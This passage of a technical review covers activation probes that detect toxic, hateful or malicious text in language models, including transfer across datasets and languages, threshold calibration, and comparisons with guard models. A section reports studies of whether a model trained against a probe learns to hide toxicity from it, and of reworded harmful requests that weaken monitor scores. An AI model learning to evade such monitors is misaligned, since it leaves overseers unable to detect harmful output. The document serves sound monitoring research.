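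Fomin's 0.912 is hard to interpret because it pools scores from probes trained on different data and tested on different datasets. In the worked example, AUC is 0.92 within each of the first two datasets but 0.87 when they are combined in equal parts, because a toxic text from the first often scores below a harmless one from the second. Pooling can therefore lower AUC even when the ranking within each dataset is unchanged. *Latent Undertow* (2026) avoids this by calculating AUC separately for seven held-out datasets that contain both classes and averaging the results. Its best probe's AUC still fell from 0.998 to 0.918, so shifts in scores between datasets can't account for the whole loss. On one of its 29 datasets, all five types of probe had an accuracy below 3%, which the paper attributes to an extreme shift in scores.

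### Harmless texts that resemble harmful ones

The hardest new datasets are those whose harmless texts look dangerous. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* trained probes on XSTest and tested them on OR-Bench, which other people wrote using a different method. The probes' AUC on OR-Bench was between 0.67 and 0.84 for the four models, compared with 0.64 for a classifier that used only the text. The probes still outperformed the text classifier, but they had lost more of their original performance than it had.

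*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) reports a similar loss on matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. Five probes with an AUC of at least 0.996 on ordinary data fell to between 0.70 and 0.86 on 70 such pairs. Within each pair, though, the harmful prompt still often scored higher than the harmless one.

These two findings are compatible if the score depends on the topic as well as on the harm. Suppose harmful prompts score 2 higher than their twins on average, individual scores vary with a standard deviation of 1, and each topic shifts both twins by a random amount with standard deviation τ. The probe ranks a pair correctly with probability Φ(2/√2) = 0.92, whatever τ is. AUC over all prompts is

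$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt{2(1+\tau^2)}}\right)$$

which is only 0.78 for τ = 1.5. A harmless question about explosives then scores above a harmful one about tax. No single threshold can correct this, even though the probe direction still separates harmful from harmless within each topic. Hateful and harmless remarks about different groups could produce the same pattern.

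## Training and calibrating a probe for content it has not seen

Several remedies reduce the performance a probe loses on a new dataset, but none makes it work equally well on every dataset. Better training data or an added instruction can improve how a probe ranks texts from a new source. Choosing a new threshold takes little effort and often recovers part of the lost accuracy, but it can't improve the ranking.

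### Training on a mixture of datasets

A probe trained on several datasets is less likely to learn one source's style as a sign of toxicity, as long as every format appears in both classes. Fomin's probe caught 43% of the malicious requests in HarmBench, while Wang and colleagues' probes for the same model caught at most 29%, probably because Fomin's training data was more varied.

Length needs the same care as format. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model. Some test prompts contained such a request next to a huge amount of ordinary code.

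| Probe | Training prompts | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average of all tokens | Short | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | Short | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention | Short and long | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Rolling attention | Short | 3.0% | 1.2% |

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. The rolling version takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest, so surrounding code can't dilute a short request. It does nearly as well on long prompts as a probe trained on them, and training on long prompts takes 22 times as much compute. But when Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as stories, the rolling probe missed 42% of them, about as many as the plain attention probe.

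None of these experiments used hateful text, and the gain from matching lengths could be much smaller for comments and tweets.

### Separate probes for each kind of toxicity

Rare kinds of toxicity may have little influence on a single toxicity probe. The Jigsaw collection of Wikipedia comments that *DAPI* uses contains 8,449 obscene comments and 7,877 insults, but only 1,405 identity attacks and 478 threats. (The paper's single probe has a validation accuracy of 91%, barely better than never flagging anything, since 90% of the comments are harmless.)

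*DAPI* trained five probes on GPT-2 Large: one for each of these categories and one for toxic comments that fit none of them. As the model wrote, the method subtracted whichever probe direction was closest to the current hidden states, or none if all pointed away from them. The Perspective API then scored the output from 0 to 1:

| Kind of toxicity | No intervention | One probe | Five probes |
|---|---|---|---|
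| Obscenity | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Insult | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Identity attack | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Threat | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.15 |

The large gains on identity attacks and threats fit the explanation that a single probe neglects rare categories. But scores for insults, a common category, also fell by almost half, so rarity can't be the only reason. Choosing a direction separately for each token may also have helped.

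Without the fifth, general probe, average toxicity was 0.27, worse than the 0.22 with a single probe. A general probe is therefore worth keeping alongside probes for named categories.

These scores are for text the model wrote. *DAPI* covers identity attacks, which overlap with hate speech, but it doesn't measure how well separate probes detect them on new datasets. Using separate probes also increases the total number of false flags. If five probes each wrongly flag 1% of harmless texts and their errors are independent, together they wrongly flag 1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%. To keep the total near 1%, each probe can wrongly flag only about 0.2%.

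### Asking the model to classify the text first

David and Fomin added a 29-token classification instruction after each input and discarded it after reading the hidden state, so it didn't change the model's reply. This adds little computation because the model doesn't have to process the message again.

They tested each probe on datasets missing from its training data. These are averages over nine malicious datasets:

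| Model | Measure | No instruction | Classes "A" and "B" | Classes "malicious" and "benign" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | AUC | 0.897 | 0.934 | 0.936 |
| | Caught at 1% false flags | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | AUC | 0.942 | 0.953 | 0.947 |
| | Caught at 1% false flags | 30% | 34% | 35% |
| Gemma-4-12B | AUC | 0.917 | 0.944 | 0.949 |
| | Caught at 1% false flags | 18% | 35% | 42% |

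The class names hardly affect AUC, but at a strict threshold they matter a lot on Llama, where the probe catches fewer malicious inputs with meaningless names than with no instruction. The instruction's wording can also lower AUC. Telling Llama to read the message carefully, without classifying it, reduced it from 0.83 to 0.63 on the password-extraction dataset Mosscap.

David and Fomin found a likely reason for the gain by examining Gemma's hidden states. For each source of attacks, they calculated the direction from the average harmless hidden state to the average malicious one. Adding a classification instruction raised the average cosine similarity between these directions from 0.18 to 0.90, so a probe trained on some sources had a much better chance of working on another.

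The datasets contain jailbreaks, prompt injections and harmful requests, but no hate speech. One could instead prompt the model to choose between "hateful" and "not hateful", though its choices may not match the dataset's definition of hate.

Another risk of reading a later token is that the score may drop when someone words a harmful request so that the model is willing to answer it, which is when a monitor is most useful. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, compared two token positions in 15 chat models, using reworded harmful requests. At the last token before the reply, a monitor reading the hidden states caught 44% of the harmful requests, compared with 32% for the models' own refusals at the same false-positive rate. But the monitor's scores at that token followed each model's decision to refuse. David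 and Fomin's instruction also moves the reading to a later token, so it is worth checking for the same problem.

### Resetting the threshold on a labelled sample

Because scores shift between sources, the threshold should come from texts collected where the probe will run. One simple method is to label a random sample of messages and set the threshold at the highest score among the harmless ones. If the true false-positive rate were above α, the probability that *m* independent harmless messages would all stay at or below the threshold is at most (1 − α)^*m*. For 95% confidence, this gives

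$$m \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

For a false-positive rate of 5%, *m* is 59, the figure in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026). For 1%, *m* rises to 299, and for 0.1%, to 2,995. The messages have to be independent, so 59 comments from one argument aren't enough.

This sample cannot be used to estimate recall, the share of hateful messages that the probe catches. If 1% of messages are hateful, someone has to label about 10,000 random messages to find 100 hateful ones for that estimate.

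A new threshold also improves scores only to a limited extent if the classifier ranks examples poorly. On the Implicit Hate Corpus, the frozen classifier trained on SBIC scored 16 points lower than the one trained on the corpus. Under the same normal approximation as before, the best threshold would recover only about 6 of those points.

One can recover more by adding labelled texts from the place of use to the training data. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a chatbot's answer could have serious consequences, such as medical ones. They started with synthetic conversations from GPT-4o and used a word-count classifier to remove examples that were identifiable from single words such as "trivial". Adding just 32 labelled examples from a test dataset's source improved AUC on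 average. Keeping the synthetic examples helped even when 256 such examples were available. The study didn't cover hate speech, but labelling 32 comments takes little enough work to be worth trying. The threshold should be set on examples that weren't used for training.

### A probe trained in English and used in Russian

A change of language can shift the scores, worsen the ranking, or both. *LLM Guardrails Probing*, a project page with downloadable probes, reports results for logistic probes trained on AEGIS 2.0, an English dataset that covers hate speech, violence, self-harm and other hazards. The researchers tested the probes on English texts and on a Russian version of the test set.

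| Model name on the page | Layer | Macro-F1, English | Macro-F1, Russian | PR-AUC, English | PR-AUC, Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-base-2B | 14 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| gemma-3-4B (instruct) | 16 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| gemma-3-4B-base | 34 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| qwen3-base-4B | 26 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| qwen3-4B-base | 36 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.75 |

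PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, doesn't depend on a threshold. For the first model, it falls only slightly in Russian, while macro-F1 falls sharply. The drop in macro-F1 is therefore mostly due to the probe's threshold, and resetting the threshold on a few hundred labelled Russian texts could probably reverse much of it.

The lowest PR-AUC values are worse than they look because a random ranking gets a PR-AUC equal to the share of unsafe texts in the test set, not 0.5. The English F1 scores imply that this share is between 53% and 70%. If it is the same in the Russian set, a PR-AUC of 0.72 may be hardly better than chance.

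The page attributes the 0.70 in Russian to instruction tuning, but it lists the same pretrained model for both Gemma-3-4B rows, so the labels may be wrong. The layer could also explain the score. Both Qwen rows also list the same model, and in both pairs the probe on the earlier layer ranks Russian texts better, although the English scores are almost identical. It may therefore be better to choose the layer using texts in the target language.

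AUC in each language is also more informative than a drop in the probe's confidence. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) applies an English probe to other languages without retraining and interprets lower confidence as a sign that the model represents harm separately in each language. But a simple downward shift in scores would also lower the probe's confidence.

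*From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) found that fine-tuning a multilingual Qwen model on English data alone helped it with hate speech in other languages. A probe might not transfer as well as a fine-tuned model.

### Why most flagged messages can be harmless

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 messages are hateful and that a probe catches 90 of them. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 harmless messages, that adds 495 false flags, and only 90 of the 585 flagged messages, or 15%, are hateful. At a false-positive rate of 1%, there are 99 false flags and precision rises to 48%. In general, with base rate π, recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*,

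$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

On a balanced benchmark, these two probes look almost equally good, with accuracies of 92.5% and 94.5% and precisions of 95% and 99%. They look similar because the benchmark has as many hateful texts as harmless ones, which keeps each probe's false flags from outnumbering its correct ones.

Real base rates can be even lower than 1%. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HateDay*, had people label 240,000 random tweets from one day in September 2022. On average, 0.7% were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. With a recall of 90%, the formula gives these precisions:

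| Share of hateful messages | 5% false-positive rate | 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced benchmark) | 95% | 99% |
| 1.7% (India) | 24% | 61% |
| 0.7% (average) | 11% | 39% |
| 0.2% (Kenya) | 3% | 15% |

Tonneau and colleagues also tested publicly available hate-speech classifiers, but no probes. Average precision (the area under the precision-recall curve) was 87% on HateCheck, 40% on academic datasets and only 9% on the random tweets. Part of this drop would occur even if the tweets were just as easy to classify, because a lower base rate reduces average precision.

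Rude tweets that weren't hateful caused many of the errors. They made up about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets from the best classifier for each language or country. They were between 2.5 times (French) and 19 times (Portuguese) as common as hateful tweets. Suppose 10% of messages are rude but not hateful, 1% are hateful, and a probe flags a fifth of the rude ones and 90% of the hateful ones. It would then flag more than twice as many rude messages as hateful ones. A false-positive rate measured only on polite comments would leave out these errors.

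The low base rate also changes what a probe's probabilities mean. If the training data were balanced, the probe's odds need to be multiplied by π/(1 − π), where π is the share of hateful messages in the new data. A probability of 0.90 is equivalent to odds of 9. If 1% of messages are hateful, the corrected odds are 9 × 0.01/0.99 ≈ 0.09, a probability of about 8%. This correction assumes that the hateful and harmless texts each resemble their counterparts in the training data.

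### Probes compared with guard models

Probes need far less computation than guard models if the model whose activations they use is already running. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) estimates that a linear probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. By the usual rule of two operations per parameter, a guard model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 16 billion per token, or about 42,000 times as many.

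On accuracy, published tables can make probes look better than they are. *Safety Beyond the Interface* compares its nonlinear probe with guard models, using scores from earlier papers. The top row adds the English F1 of the linear probes from *LLM Guardrails Probing*:

| Classifier | F1 on AEGIS 2.0 | F1 on BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes, 2 to 4 billion-parameter models | 84–86% | – |
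| Nonlinear probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 82.7% |
| WildGuard | 81.9% | 84.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 77.3% | – |
| Llama Guard 2 | 76.8% | 71.8% |
| MD-Judge | – | 86.7% |
| BeaverDam | – | 89.9% |

The probes were trained on examples from the same dataset they were tested on, while the general-purpose guard models probably were not trained on AEGIS. The table therefore compares the probes' in-dataset accuracy with the guard models' transfer accuracy.

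Tests on new data favour the larger classifiers. When McKenzie and colleagues allowed 1% false flags, their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language-model classifier caught 55%. Kramár and colleagues combined the error rates on all their test sets into one number, in which wrongly flagging ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as missing an attack. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the requests, had an error of 2.0%, their chosen probe 2.6% and a plain linear probe 6.2%. (The paper's text says that a variant of the chosen probe beats every language model, but its main table puts that variant at 2.5%, behind both Flash and Pro.)

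A small text classifier is also a useful baseline. On the reworded requests from Mishra and colleagues, linear probes applied at the end of the user's message did about as well as sentence-embedding classifiers trained on the same examples. If that also holds for hate speech, the main reason to prefer a probe is that it takes less compute.

Because a probe takes so little compute, it works well as a first filter. Kramár and colleagues used the probe's result for the clear cases and sent the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error than either classifier alone, although the error bars were wide. For hate speech, suppose a probe catches 95 of the 100 hateful messages in the example above and wrongly flags 20% of the 9,900 harmless ones. A guard model then checks only 2,075 of the 10,000 messages. If it catches 90% of the hateful messages among those and wrongly flags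 1% of the harmless ones, the pair catches about 86 hateful messages with a precision of 81%. This assumes the guard model is as accurate on messages the probe got wrong as on any others, which is optimistic.

A probe is a poor choice for removing posts automatically unless its precision at the real base rate is very high. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) also points out that a probe is tied to the hidden states of one model, so it can't screen messages before that model runs or protect a closed model behind an API. If a moderation team has to run a large language model just to get hidden states for the probe, most of the cost advantage disappears.

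### Using a probe direction to change the model

The effect of subtracting a probe direction from a model's hidden states also depends on the dataset. With a single direction, *DAPI* cut the toxicity of GPT-2 Large's output by 46% on RealToxicityPrompts but by only 20% on FairPrism, another set of prompts. The full method cut it by 79% and 37%. The output on FairPrism was less toxic to begin with, which may explain some of the difference.

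Wehner and Fritz used probe scores to train a language model, Gemma-3-1B. They worried that the model would learn to hide toxicity from the probe without becoming less toxic. The model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments, and they used a probe to pick the least and most toxic of the five. They then trained the model with DPO to prefer the less toxic reply. For comparison, they repeated this using a RoBERTa toxicity classifier instead of the probe.

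| Who chose the replies | Toxic replies after training | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, newly trained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Before training, 23% of the model's replies were toxic. Held-out probes, which were trained on other comments and not used in the model's training, could still detect toxicity afterwards. Surprisingly, detection suffered most when the model's training used no probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training on probe-based preferences helps preserve the features that distinguish toxic replies from harmless ones.

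The numbers are noisy because they come from one training run and only 100 test prompts, so 11% and 14% differ by just three replies. RoBERTa also classified the replies as toxic or not, which favours the version trained with it.

In a second experiment, Wehner and Fritz fine-tuned the model on toxic comments, with a penalty for high probe scores. The share of toxic replies rose from 22% to 35%, compared with 38% without the penalty. After fine-tuning, the probe used for the penalty had an AUC of 0.942, while newly trained probes reached 0.973. The researchers think training mainly lowered the scores and left their order intact, so a lower threshold would restore much of the accuracy. Anyone who trains a model against a probe should recalibrate or retrain the probe before using it as a monitor.

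All of this took place within one comment collection. If a probe partly responds to the names of groups, training a model against it could teach the model to avoid mentioning those groups, and the falling probe score would look like success.

### What a report on a toxicity probe should state

- The definition of the positive label, who assigned the labels, and how many a recheck found wrong.
- The base rate in the training and test data, and what a program that never flags anything would score.
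- The model, layer, pooling and classifier, and which data the researchers used to choose them.
- AUC, and recall at a stated false-positive rate, with margins of error.
- The score of a word-count or sentence-embedding classifier trained and tested on the same texts.
- AUC on each dataset left out of training, and in each language where the probe will run.
- The threshold, the sample it came from, and the expected precision at the base rate in use.
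- False-positive rates on rude but not hateful texts, on counter-speech, and on harmless texts that mention each group.
- For a probe used to change a model, toxicity ratings from an independent classifier and the AUC of a probe trained afterwards.
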